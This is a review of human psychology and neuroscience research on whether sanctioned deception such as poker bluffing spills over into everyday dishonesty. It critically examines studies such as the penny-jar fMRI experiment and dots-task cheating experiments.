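# Human evidence on spillover from practised or permitted deception to everyday dishonesty

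## The question and how dishonesty is measured

Some people deceive often and with permission. Poker players bluff, negotiators conceal the price they would accept, and undercover officers and spies live for months under false names. Psychologists, economists and criminologists have asked whether this makes them more likely to deceive in settings where others expect the truth. Spillover here means a change in honesty in one setting caused by deceiving in another.

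Suppose a professional poker player bluffs several times an evening, representing weak hands as strong ones. The rules allow this and the opponents do the same. On the way home, the player fills in a travel expense claim for a sponsor, who won't check whether the taxi cost $30 or $45. The bluffs are sanctioned deception, which means deceiving where the rules of a game, a job or an instruction allow or require it, whether or not the deceived person has agreed. Claiming $45 for a $30 taxi is unsanctioned deception, because the sponsor's rules call for honesty. The question is whether years of bluffing make the player more likely to overclaim.

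Discussions of this issue often merge escalation, spillover and skill, which need separate evidence. Escalation is growth in the size or frequency of lies within the same task or setting. The player's bluffs may grow larger or more frequent over the years without any effect on the expense claim. Spillover is an effect of the bluffing on that claim. Practice may also make the player better at deceiving without making the player more willing to do it elsewhere. Van Brocklin (2010) describes, in *Can Lying for Justice Change You?*, asking police officers in training sessions across the United States whether lying could change them. Her favourite reply was "Yeah, hopefully I've gotten better at it." That officer reported a gain in skill, but his willingness to lie off duty is unknown. Skill can still matter indirectly, because a better liar is less likely to get caught. If practised people lie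 more in a study, researchers have to work out whether those people became more willing to lie or only more confident of success.

### Bok and Carr

Two writers set out the opposing positions long before anyone ran the relevant experiments. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued for one of them in *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978). Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, paraphrases her argument as a strong presumption against lying, which a lie overcomes only if a reasonable public would accept the liar's reasons. Liars are poor judges of whether their own lies meet this test, because they easily persuade themselves that the cause is good, and the people they lie to seldom agree.

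Bok's worry about spread follows from that bias. She argues that a person who has found one acceptable reason to lie will find that it covers more and more cases. A June 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books quotes two of her examples. Doctors who give placebos to unwitting patients as therapy may carry the deception over into experiments, and people who decide that an enemy has no right to the truth may stop looking for alternatives to lying. Both examples are plausible, but neither includes measurements. The placebo example also stays inside medicine, so it is closer to escalation than to spillover into everyday dishonesty, such as cheating on taxes.

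Some writers on policing make a more pointed version of this claim. Van Brocklin credits Bok, without a page reference, with the observation that an officer who grows comfortable with lies and their justification tends to become casual about both. Skolnick (1985) argued in *Deception by Police* that when judges accept deception during investigations, detectives come to see it as more acceptable in interrogation and testimony, and so practise it more. The Cato Institute's *Broken Trust* makes the claim about present-day policing, saying that the skills and justifications officers develop by deceiving suspects "naturally bleed over" into perjury and false reports. That passage asserts a causal link without testing it. A detective who lies to a suspect and later lies in court about the same case may tell both lies to get a conviction, without the first having caused the second.

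Albert Carr took the other side in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968). In passages collected in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he compares business to poker, where it is "right and proper to bluff a friend" out of the rewards of a good hand and nobody thinks worse of the bluffer. In Carr's view, most business bluffing likewise has no bearing on the bluffer's morality. His claim most relevant to spillover is that people at the office "cease to be private citizens" and become game players under a somewhat different set of standards, a line quoted by Theology of Work, a site on religion and working life.

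Carr makes a moral judgement, that a bluff within the rules wrongs nobody, and a psychological one, that people can keep one set of standards for work and another for private life. A College of Charleston course outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, lists four empirical claims in his article: that ordinary business practice breaks the rules of private morality, that most business people accept this, that success requires it, and that those who do follow the ordinary rules do so out of self-interest. None of these claims concerns how business people behave at home, so they could all be true even if bluffing at work made people less honest in private.

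It is also unclear where the game ends. *Of Dice and Men*, a critique of the poker analogy, objects that Carr treats poker as interchangeable with games in general, although only some games involve bluffing. The false $45 expense claim is a move in the game if the game is business as a whole, but if the game is only the negotiation or the hand of cards, the claim falls outside it and private morality applies. Two people with identical training in bluffing could therefore differ in honesty only because they draw the boundary in different places.

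If Bok is right, years of justified bluffing should make the poker player more likely to pad a claim, but if Carr is right, they should make no difference.

### How practice could change honesty, or seem to

Researchers have proposed several ways that practising deception could lead to wider dishonesty. One is emotional adaptation, in which an emotional response such as discomfort at lying weakens with repetition. A player who no longer feels uncomfortable when bluffing may also feel no discomfort when lying on an expense form. Another is reduced effort. Liars have to hold back the truth and keep their false version consistent, and practice may make this easier.

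Moral disengagement is reasoning that lets people break their own standards without blaming themselves. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, a review of research on justification, describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some rolled once, while others rolled three times but were told to report only the first roll. Those who rolled three times lied more, and the pattern of their reports suggested that they gave the highest of the three numbers. Seeing that number, even on a roll that didn't count, seems to have been enough for them to justify reporting it.

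According to the same review, people lie only as far as they can still feel honest. This suggests another route to spillover, in which people who have told many lies come to see themselves as liars, and one more lie no longer lowers their self-respect.

Norms tied to a role work against spillover. A person who follows one set of rules as a player and another as an employee can bluff in a game at night and file an accurate expense claim the next morning. This restates Carr's psychological claim as a mechanism, and it predicts no spillover as long as the person recognises which role applies.

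A selection effect is a difference between groups that exists because certain people enter or stay in an activity, even if the activity doesn't change them. Research on economics and business students shows how hard this is to rule out. In *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of many experiments, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) note that several studies found these students more dishonest than others, while some found no difference. Their training may have taught them to maximise profit, or more selfish applicants may have chosen the subject. A difference in honesty between poker players and other people could likewise come from playing poker or from who chooses to play.

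The mechanisms do not all apply equally to permitted deception. A bluff that all the players accept needs no excuse and gives the bluffer little reason to feel like a liar, so moral disengagement and a changed self-image are less likely. Repeated deception could make lying easier whether or not it is permitted. It could also lead to emotional adaptation, provided the permitted lie caused some discomfort at first. Evidence from people who lied against the rules may therefore not apply to permitted deception.

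### The main measures

Earlier research relied largely on case studies and on surveys in which people described their own dishonesty. Since the 2000s, researchers have used experiments in which people can earn money by lying. Gerlach and colleagues pooled results from four of the most common designs.

In a sender-receiver game, one player knows how much two options pay and sends another player a true or false message about which is better. The receiver, who does not know the payoffs, then chooses one option for both players. In a coin-flip task, people flip a coin in private and earn money if they report the winning side. A die-roll task works the same way but has more outcomes, and the payment can depend on the number reported, such as $1 for a one and $6 for a six. In a matrix task, people search grids of twelve numbers for the pair that adds up to 10.00, then pay themselves for the number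 of grids they say they solved.

The table gives the averages from the meta-analysis. The "standardised report" is how far reports exceeded the honest level, as a percentage of the largest possible excess.

| Task | Who typically loses by the lie | What researchers can see | Standardised report | Share of people who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | The other player | Each person's lie | 51% | 51% |
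| Coin flip | No identifiable person | The group's average | 31% | 30% |
| Die roll | No identifiable person | The group's average | 30% | 52% at most |
| Matrix task | No identifiable person | Either, depending on the design | 17% | 48% |

Researchers can't see who lied in the coin-flip and die-roll tasks, so they estimate lying from the group's reports. Suppose 60% of participants report winning a fair coin flip. About 50% really won and have no reason to say otherwise, so the other 10 percentage points come from losers who lied. That means about (60 − 50) / 50 = 20% of losers lied. For dice, researchers look at the lowest number, which nobody would report falsely. An honest group reports it about 17% of the time. If only 8% report it, then about (17 − 8) / 17 = 53% of those who rolled it claimed something better. This is an upper estimate for the whole group, since the people who rolled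 lowest had the most to gain by lying.

This privacy makes the tasks imprecise. If 100 people flip a coin once each and 60 report a win, the estimated rate of lying is 20%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. If a study compares 100 bluffers with 100 non-bluffers, their rates of lying must differ by roughly 27 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. A small coin-flip study that finds no spillover therefore rules out only a very large effect.

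The tasks also differ in the kind of lie they measure. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) divides measures of lying into those that harm an abstract person, such as the experimenter, and those that harm a concrete one, such as another participant. A poker bluff resembles the sender-receiver game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The expense claim looks more like the die roll, because the loss falls on an organisation rather than a specific person. Gerlach and colleagues knew of no study that had directly compared the sender-receiver game with any of the other tasks, so results from one kind of test may not apply to the other.

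Even the individual measures can be wrong. A participant in a matrix task may miscount or honestly believe a wrong answer is correct. Some senders in sender-receiver games tell the truth because they expect the receiver to disbelieve it, and the experimenter records this as honesty. Practised bluffers might be especially likely to use this tactic.

### What a decisive study would look like

An ideal study would recruit people with no history of professional deception and randomly assign them to groups for several weeks. One group would play a game that rewards bluffing. A second would play an equally long and competitive game, for the same prizes, in which bluffing is impossible. The second group is needed to separate the effect of deceiving from the effect of competing for money. A third group might deceive partners who had been promised honesty, which would show whether permission makes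 a difference.

Some time later, different organisers in a different place would give everyone a disguised chance to cheat, such as a travel reimbursement form with no receipts required. A similar test before the training would provide a baseline, and a separate test of how well participants deceive would distinguish skill from willingness. The researchers would have to include everyone they assigned in the analysis, even those who dropped out, because selection would bias the comparison again if people who disliked bluffing quit and were left out.

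Such a study would need many participants. If bluffing raised the share of losers who lie about a coin flip from 20% to 30%, reported wins would rise only from 60% to 65%. With one flip per person, researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. Having each person flip several times would reduce that number, but a long series of unverified flips makes the purpose of the test easier to guess.

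Disguising a test of honesty can also distort its results. Gerlach and colleagues found less dishonesty in experiments that deceived their participants, and less still in those that secretly traced individual results, as about three quarters of the matrix tasks did. Participants may have become suspicious and behaved more honestly. People who have just spent weeks learning to spot bluffs could be quicker to suspect a trick than the comparison group. If only they saw through the test, they would look more honest than they are.

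### How far to trust the literature

Gerlach and colleagues analysed the choices of 44,050 participants. They report 565 experiments in their abstract, but their breakdown by task adds up to 558. They concluded that almost all measures of dishonest behaviour showed substantial evidence of publication bias, which means that striking results are published more often than dull ones.

The individual tests gave more mixed results. One checks whether small, imprecise experiments yield more extreme results than large ones. For the standardised report, it found only marginal evidence of this pattern, and only in matrix tasks. Two bias corrections lowered the matrix average a lot and the die-roll average somewhat, while one of them raised the average for sender-receiver games. For the share of people who lied, the pattern appeared in coin-flip tasks, so the 30% in the table is probably too high.

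These tests concern how much people lie on average. Spillover studies report differences between groups, which selective publication can distort even when the averages are sound. For example, ten laboratories might compare bluffers with non-bluffers, and only the two that found a gap might publish. We can't tell from the meta-analysis how often that has happened. It covers only anonymous, one-shot experiments, which excludes designs that follow the same person through repeated lies. The participants were also a narrow group. Students made 63% of the choices, and probably few of them had worked in jobs that involved deceiving people. The median age was 24, and most experiments took place in the United States, Germany and other rich Western countries.

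Corrections for publication bias are not designed to detect fabricated data. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a well-known 2012 paper reporting that people fill in forms more honestly when they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The paper offered no evidence on spillover. Its retraction came more than three years after Gerlach and colleagues closed their search in January 2018, and their averages use data as the original researchers supplied or published them.

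## Brain imaging of people who lie repeatedly

Two of the proposed routes to spillover, emotional adaptation and reduced effort, happen inside the liar and can't be seen in a reported die roll, so researchers have looked for them with brain scanners. In the best-known study, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2016, Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot gave people repeated chances to lie for money. They reported that as the lies grew, a brain region associated with emotion responded less and less to them.

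### The penny-jar experiments

Each participant met a partner, who was an actor. The participant then saw a large photograph of a glass jar of pennies for three seconds and advised the partner on how much money it held. The partner supposedly saw a smaller photograph for one second, read the advice and submitted an estimate on behalf of both. The jars held between £15 and £35, and only the participant knew this range.

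Payment rules changed between blocks of 60 trials. In the baseline block, both people earned more for an accurate estimate, so honest advice paid best. Before each of the other blocks, the researchers privately told the participant the new rule and said the partner still believed accuracy paid them both. Under one rule, the participant earned more the further the partner overestimated, but the partner earned more for accuracy, so inflated advice helped the participant and hurt the partner. Under another, overestimates paid both people. Under a third, they paid the partner and cost the participant money.

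The researchers measured dishonesty as a participant's advice about a jar minus the same participant's average advice about that jar in the baseline block. Suppose a participant values a jar at £22 and then £24 in the baseline block, an average of £23. When overestimates pay, the same participant advises £27 the first time the jar appears and £32 the second time. The lies are £4 and £9. This measure doesn't depend on confessions, and it doesn't use the jar's true contents, so someone who is bad at judging pennies isn't counted as a liar.

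The researchers calculated how steeply dishonesty rose over the block for each of the 55 people in this first experiment. Dishonesty rose when lies helped the participant and hurt the partner (t = 3.38, P = 0.001) and when they helped both (t = 2.25, P = 0.03), but not when they helped only the partner (t = −0.27, P = 0.79). The t statistic is an effect divided by its standard error. In a sample this size, a value beyond about 2 in either direction would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect.

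The average lie was about £7 when it hurt the partner and about £13 when it helped both. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), *Nature Neuroscience*'s commentary on the paper, describes the growth as small but gradual. The group's average lie on each trial correlated with trial number at 0.66 and 0.83 under the two rules that rewarded the participant for lying. Averaging 55 people smooths out their individual ups and downs, so these correlations show a steady drift in the group but don't mean that a typical person's lies grew a lot.

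Participants barely lied when lying cost them money, so that block could hardly show escalation. The researchers ran a second experiment, with 25 people in the final analysis, in which a lie changed only one person's pay. Participants lied for their partner at a steady level from the start. When lying benefited themselves, they were nearly honest at first and lied more as the block went on. This happened both when overestimates paid and when underestimates paid (t = 2.66 in each case), which rules out a general drift towards bigger numbers. Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected lies for the partner too.

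The design makes it hard to explain the growth in dishonesty as a response to rewards. Participants received no feedback, and the amount at stake varied randomly from trial to trial without their knowing it, so they could not learn from experience that bigger lies earned more. They also believed that one randomly chosen trial would set their pay, so they could not get used to growing winnings.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 45% of participants said that the study concerned dishonesty or trust, but they lied about as much as the others and their lies grew at a similar rate. Nobody guessed that it concerned escalation. Suspicion about the partner is a larger worry. In the second experiment, only three of the 35 people tested said they had reservations about the partner. When the researchers revealed that the partner was an actor, ten said they had suspected it, and the researchers excluded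 them. The first experiment asked only about reservations, so some of its 55 participants may have thought they weren't deceiving anyone.

Garrett and colleagues concluded that repeated lying escalates only when it serves the liar's self-interest. If that held outside the laboratory, an undercover officer who lies only for an investigation would be at less risk of escalation than a poker player who bluffs for money. But the finding may not apply to poker, because the player's opponents have agreed to be bluffed, whereas the partner in the experiment had not agreed to be deceived.

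### What changed in the amygdala

Twenty-five of the 55 people in the first experiment did the task during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. The researchers chose in advance which brain region to study. They searched a database of combined imaging studies for areas where reported activity is associated with the word "emotion". The resulting map, based on 11,406 studies, lay mostly in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain that responds to emotional events.

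Because the lies were growing, the researchers tested whether a lie of a given size produced a weaker response late in the block than early on, rather than looking for a simple fall in activity. They multiplied the size of each lie by the number of trials left and divided by 100. A £5 lie on the first of 60 trials scores 5 × 0.60 = 3.0, and the same lie with ten trials left scores 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. If the brain adapts, its response should follow these scores. The model also included lie size and time as separate terms, so the combined score could explain only the variation in response that those two did not.

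The response followed the scores when lies helped the participant and hurt the partner (t = 2.36, P = 0.027). When lies would have helped only the partner, the trend was weak and in the opposite direction. Activity in the region did not fall over the block as a whole (t = 0.08), but the link between the size of a lie and the response to it weakened. Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, a news report on the study, describes a broader effect, in which activity was high when participants first lied and then declined.

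A further analysis tested whether a weaker response came before a bigger lie. The researchers divided the brain signal on each trial by the size of the lie, which gave a response per pound, and calculated how far this had dropped since the previous trial. They then compared the drop with the growth of the next lie:

- drop = (previous signal ÷ previous lie) − (current signal ÷ current lie)
- growth = next lie − current lie

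Suppose a £4 lie produces a signal of 0.8 in arbitrary units, or 0.20 per pound. The next lie, of £6, produces a signal of 0.6, or 0.10 per pound. The signal per pound has dropped by 0.10, and if adaptation weakens restraint, the lie after that should exceed £6. Across the 25 people, larger drops predicted larger increases in dishonesty when lies were selfish (t = 2.48, P = 0.021). As a check, the researchers paired each person's brain data with someone else's behaviour 1,000 times, and the link was absent in over 95% of these runs.

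This calculation has a weakness, because the current lie appears in both quantities. fMRI signals can fall below their baseline. If the signal stayed at −0.6 throughout and the lies varied randomly around £5, the response per pound would be −0.20 after a £3 lie and −0.10 after a £6 lie, so the smaller lie would produce the bigger "drop". A small lie would also tend to be followed by a larger one, because the next lie would probably be closer to the average. Drops in the response and growth in lying would then go together without any adaptation. If the signal were positive, the same arithmetic would work against the reported result. The check with mismatched people deals with this problem only if the researchers divided each signal by the other person's lies, and it is unclear from their description whether they did.

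The comparison between blocks also can't show that the amygdala responds differently to selfish and generous lies. In the scanner, participants told almost no lies in the block that rewarded only the partner, so the comparison is between lies and honest advice. The participants who did lie for the partner were in the second experiment, which had no scanning.

Ariely also co-authored the retracted paper on signing forms. Garrett collected the data for the penny-jar study, and Garrett and Sharot analysed them.

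### From brain activity to emotion

Garrett and colleagues suggest that participants felt less and less when they lied, but call this interpretation speculative. They are inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region, which is risky because most regions are active in many mental states. The amygdala, for example, responds to both pleasant and unpleasant events. The researchers think a pleasant feeling is unlikely here because the nucleus accumbens, which responds strongly to rewards, showed no similar pattern. The anterior insula, which some studies connect with negative feelings, showed a weaker version of the amygdala's pattern.

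Even if the fading response was negative, it could have been fear of exposure or nervousness about an unfamiliar task rather than guilt. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of the region's functions, offers an interpretation that doesn't depend on feelings. It suggests that the amygdala may encode moral standards, and that weaker standards allow larger lies.

The behavioural results give some reason to doubt that lies grew because people felt less guilty about the partner. Lies grew about as fast when they helped the partner as when they hurt the partner (P = 0.67 for the difference). If people were getting used to cheating the partner, lies should have grown faster when the partner lost money. Fading discomfort at saying something false could still explain the growth in both cases, and a sample of 55 could miss a moderate difference.

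Engelmann and Fehr wrote that future research needs to establish the link between emotion and adaptation more firmly. They proposed measuring bodily arousal while people adapt to lying and asking them what they feel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpersonal brain synchronization under bluffing in strategic games*, cite evidence that people who deceive under a high penalty show stronger skin responses, a sign of sweating. Arousal alone would therefore not show whether guilt had faded, because a liar who sweats less over time may feel less guilty or may have stopped expecting to be caught.

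In general, growing confidence is a plausible alternative explanation to emotional adaptation. *The role of oxytocin on self‐serving lying* describes an experiment in which participants, some of whom had taken the hormone oxytocin, had three chances to misreport an outcome. Reports differed significantly from an honest pattern only in the oxytocin group's third round. The researchers suggest that these participants may have grown more confident that they would not be caught, but did not ask them how confident they were. In the penny-jar task, 60 trials without consequences could also have made participants more confident.

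The imaging results also come from just 25 people and have P values between 0.02 and 0.03. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the results "need to be replicated in a larger sample of participants". He also wanted researchers to examine the many other brain regions that help generate and regulate emotion.

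Later studies with different tasks have not consistently found escalation. *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2020) found that cheating neither rose nor fell during the experiment. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, lying tended to decline. The paper suggests that payment may explain the difference, because its experiment rewarded every correct trial, while Garrett and colleagues promised to pay for one trial chosen at random. People who are rewarded on every trial may get used to both the money and the lying, and lose interest in them.

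Even if the emotional interpretation is right, the experiment shows escalation, not spillover. Participants told every lie in one task, to one partner who expected accurate advice, and the researchers did not test their honesty anywhere else. Garrett and colleagues propose in their discussion that a weaker amygdala response could also affect risk-taking or violence, but they had no data on either.

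### A drug that may have increased cheating

Fading emotion can increase lying only if emotion was limiting it before. Garrett and colleagues support this premise with 1964 research by Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané. Some students took a mild sympatholytic, a drug that dampens the part of the nervous system that makes the heart race. Those who responded to the drug were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as those who took a placebo.

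Macmillan Learning's textbook exercise *The Two-Factor Theory of Emotion* appears to describe the same experiment. Without telling the college students taking part, the experimenter gave them either adrenaline, which raises arousal, or chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser that lowers it. The students then graded their own psychology exams in private.

The experiment changed arousal directly, which a brain scan cannot do. But the doubling applies only to students who responded to the drug. People whose bodies respond strongly to a tranquilliser may differ from others in ways that also affect cheating, and a placebo group has no equivalent subset to compare them with. A tranquilliser can also make people drowsy or less worried about getting caught, so reduced guilt may not explain the extra cheating. If the finding is sound, it supports the claim that arousal restrains cheating. It does not support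 the adaptation hypothesis that practice at lying removes this restraint, because a drug, rather than lying, lowered the students' arousal.

### Habitual cheats and honest people

The other proposed mechanism is that practice makes lying take less effort. Psychologists disagree about how much effort lying takes to begin with. Some think people are tempted to cheat by default and need self-control to stay honest (the "will" hypothesis), while others think honesty comes naturally and cheating requires control (the "grace" hypothesis).

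Speer and colleagues tested these ideas with 40 people in a scanner. Participants looked at pairs of pictures and reported whether they had found three differences, without having to point them out. A "yes" earned up to 40 cents. The researchers told them that every pair contained three differences, but half contained only one or two, as Abe (2020) explains in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*. A "yes" to one of those pairs was false, so the researchers could identify individual lies. No participant guessed that the study concerned honesty.

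On average, participants cheated on 26% of their opportunities, but some cheated only once or twice and others nearly every time. They cheated on 36% of the pairs with two differences and 16% of the pairs with one. Speer and colleagues interpret this as a preference for smaller lies. The gap could partly reflect honest mistakes, since someone who has found two real differences needs to imagine only one more.

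Greater activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region at the front of the brain that helps people hold back a response, was associated with honesty in people who usually cheated and with cheating in people who were usually honest. Speer and colleagues concluded that people need control to go against their default.

In their statistical model, the effect of activity in this region on the log-odds of cheating is 0.42 − 0.38c, where c is how far a person's cheating lies above the average, apparently in standard deviations. More activity therefore goes with more cheating for an average participant (c = 0, effect +0.42) but with less cheating at c = 2 (effect −0.34). The sign changes at roughly c = 1.1, which corresponds to cheating on about 55% of chances, so by this estimate only people who cheated more than that needed control to be honest.

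Response times in another experiment fit the same idea. In *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, Shuster and Levy (2020) scanned people playing a sender-receiver game. Lies took no longer than truths on average, but participants who lied often were slower to tell the truth, and mostly honest participants were slower to lie (r = −0.8).

These results suggest that practice could matter by changing a person's default. Years of deceiving might move it from honesty towards lying, so that honesty would become the choice that takes effort, at work and perhaps elsewhere. But both experiments compared people who already differed on the day of the test, and neither followed anyone through such a change. Speer and colleagues also caution that people who cheat in their task may not cheat in other settings.

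The brain seems to override an honest default differently from a dishonest one, as Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) concluded in a follow-up, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*. A person's default also seems to affect how they react to stress. *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* reports that when the analysis included all participants, stress increased cheating mainly among those who already cheated.

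*Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* deals more directly with how often people lie. It measured brain activity with light sensors on the scalp and reports that signals from regions involved in holding back responses could distinguish lies from truths in infrequent liars but not in frequent ones. Frequent liars may find lying easier, as the practice account predicts, or they may find telling the truth harder, which would also shrink the difference. Reaction-time studies that train people to lie can better separate these possibilities.

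### Bluffing in the scanner

The studies described so far involve lies to someone who expected the truth. Researchers have also scanned people while they bluffed, which is closer to the poker player's situation. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which novices played simplified poker in a scanner against a person or a computer. They bluffed on 54% of weak hands. Activity in the temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that helps people work out what others are thinking, was associated with bluffing against a person but not against a computer.

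Wang and colleagues studied 32 pairs of players with light sensors over the same region on the right side. In each round, one player received a high or low card and chose to bet or fold, and the other then decided whether to call the bet. A bet on a low card counted as a bluff. Players took longer to bluff than to fold when they faced a human opponent and a high penalty for being called. Activity in the two players' brains also rose and fell together more closely during bluffs, which the researchers attribute to the players trying to read each other's intentions. They found no significant increase in activity in the bluffer's brain alone.

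Imaging studies of unsanctioned lying show a partly similar pattern. Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, found activity in the right temporo-parietal junction when people chose for themselves whether to deceive. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, repeated an earlier experiment on deceptive messages and found more activity in the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain. The increase appeared whenever participants meant to deceive, even by sending a true message that they expected the opponent to disbelieve.

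Shuster and Levy instead found that the right temporo-parietal junction was more active when people told the truth than when they lied. Their game gave receivers a strong reason to follow the sender's message, because two of the four options paid nothing. Senders therefore had little need to predict whether the receiver would believe them, but they had to consider how much a lie would cost the receiver. The region's activity also varied with the size of that loss. This suggests that the region responds to thinking about another person, whether to outwit or to spare them, rather than to deception itself.

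Lying in Shuster and Levy's game was associated with activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the insula. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Unfolding the Spatial and Temporal Neural Processing of Making Dishonest Choices*, also found stronger activity in the anterior insula and in the striatum, which processes rewards, when 25 people made dishonest choices in an exchange game. If the insula's response reflects discomfort, it would be useful to test whether it also appears during a permitted bluff. Wang and colleagues could not have detected that response because they recorded only from the temporo-parietal area.

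Bluffing therefore resembles lying mainly because both involve predicting an opponent, which honest players also do when they guess whether someone else is bluffing. This resemblance is not evidence that bluffers feel the discomfort that emotional adaptation would reduce. Light sensors on the scalp detect activity only about three centimetres into the head, which is too shallow to reach the amygdala. Wang and colleagues also compared bluffs with folds, not early bluffs with late ones. To test whether permitted deception leads to emotional adaptation, researchers would have to scan the same people over many bluffs and then again while they lied to someone who expected the truth.

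## Experiments on whether lying grows within a task

In the penny-jar experiments, selfish lies grew over 60 trials. Other researchers have looked for the same growth in different tasks. Emotional adaptation and moral disengagement both predict this growth. If, even within one task, repeated lying does not make people lie more, those two mechanisms are unlikely to lead a poker player to pad an expense claim.

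### When temptation rises slowly

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and two colleagues tested whether people cheat more when the reward for cheating rises in small steps. They reasoned that people can easily excuse a small violation and then extend that excuse to a slightly larger one.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, a summary for general readers, describes one of four experiments. Seventy-three students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the sheets let the researchers compare each student's claims with their answers. One group earned $0.25 per correct answer in the first round, $1.00 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. A third group earned $2.50 throughout.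 Students whose pay rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

The group on constant pay is the most informative comparison. Those students had two rounds at the top rate to notice that nobody seemed to be checking. If noticing this were all that mattered, they should have cheated at least as much as the students whose pay rose in steps, but they cheated less. Students whose pay rose may have come to excuse more cheating with each step, but contrast could also explain the difference, since $2.50 looks more generous after $0.25 and $1.00. With about 24 students in each group, the doubling is also a rough estimate.

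*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) describes and reanalyses another experiment, in which Welsh and colleagues measured excuses directly. For 50 rounds, 92 people judged which side of a box held more dots, and in some rounds the wrong answer paid better. One group had these tempting rounds more and more often as the task went on, while the other had them only in the last five rounds. Just before those five rounds, everyone rated four excuses for choosing the wrong side, such as how quickly the dots had disappeared. The first group cheated more at the end. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, attributed part of the difference to moral disengagement.

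The timing weakens that conclusion. When the participants rated the excuses, the gradual group had already had many chances to cheat and the abrupt group had had none, so only the gradual group had anything to excuse. In the reanalysis, 26.1% of the gradual group (12 people) and 6.5% of the abrupt group (three people) gave the better-paid answer in all of the last five rounds. All 15 had begun their unbroken run of better-paid answers before they saw the questionnaire. The excuses may have helped them continue, but they may equally have been a response to cheating that had already begun.

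### Cheating to the end of the dots task

Reeck and Ariely wanted to know whether people who cheat now and then eventually cheat at every opportunity. In their first experiment, 36 students saw 20 dots for one second and said whether more lay to the left or right of a diagonal line. They did this 100 times without pay and then 100 times for pay. In the paid round, "right" earned 5 cents and "left" earned half a cent, whether or not the answer was correct. Of the 100 patterns, 14 were ties and 52 had more dots on the left, so an honest answer to each of those 52 cost the student 4.5 cents.

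The instructions still asked which side had more dots. In a separate test of similar instructions, all 29 people agreed that this was the task, and they rated answering for the money as very dishonest. The students wrongly chose "right" on 9% of the left-heavy patterns without pay and on 51% with pay.

Reeck and Ariely classed people as continuous cheaters if they gave only the better-paid answer on the last 10% of tempting trials (roughly the last five in this experiment) and on any other trials between them. By this definition, 19 of the 36 students (52.8%) became continuous cheaters. Their unbroken runs of better-paid answers began anywhere from the 3rd trial to the 89th, and on average around the 41st.

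The second experiment had 78 students, no ties and only 40 tempting patterns, and the share fell to 19.2% (15 people). The reason for the drop is unclear. In both experiments, people answered faster once their run had begun. In the first, the average time on tempting patterns fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign that people had stopped deliberating and so had disengaged morally. But anyone who has decided to press the same key every time can answer faster, whether or not they have disengaged morally.

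A third experiment varied what 79 participants saw between trials. Half saw their total earnings, and the other half saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right". Of those who saw their earnings, 45.0% became continuous cheaters, compared with 10.3% of those who saw their answer counts. Reeck and Ariely conclude that people find it harder to disengage when they can see their own behaviour.

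Two other explanations fit the results. People who saw the running total could see after every false answer that the lie had been rewarded and that nobody had objected, while the other group got no such confirmation. The tally of answers may also have reminded people that the researchers were keeping a record. The running total can't be essential, however, because Reeck and Ariely found continuous cheating in other researchers' data from participants who had not seen one.

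They also reanalysed an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which 89 people played a rigged slot machine before each of four paid rounds of the dots task. Some always won $2.50 and others always lost it. Among the losers, the share of continuous cheaters rose from 38.3% in the first round to 66.0% in the fourth. Among the winners, it rose from 19.0% to 26.2%, or from eight people to 11. The losers' increase may not be escalation, because their reason to cheat grew along with their losses, which had reached $10 by the final round. The winners had no such grievance, and their cheating changed little.

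### Who counts as having changed

Reeck and Ariely describe continuous cheating as a transition, but their definition depends only on behaviour at the end of the round. Someone who cheats on every trial therefore also meets it, without having changed their behaviour. In the second and third experiments, the earliest "transition" came on the first trial.

In the second experiment, nine of the 78 people (about 12%) appear to have moved from partial to constant cheating. Reeck and Ariely's test comparing people's response times before and during the run had eight degrees of freedom, which implies that it included nine people. The other six of the 15 apparently had no tempting trials before their run began, so they had cheated at every opportunity.

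Some of those nine may not have changed much either. The eventual continuous cheaters in this experiment were already cheating on 46.8% of tempting trials before their runs began, compared with 17.8% for everyone else. The definition also exaggerates the change, because a run can only start after a lower-paid answer. For example, a person might cheat on eight of ten tempting trials in random order and happen to be honest on the second and fourth. The run would start at the fifth, so the cheating rate would be 50% before it and 100% from then on, even though the person's tendency to cheat was the same throughout.

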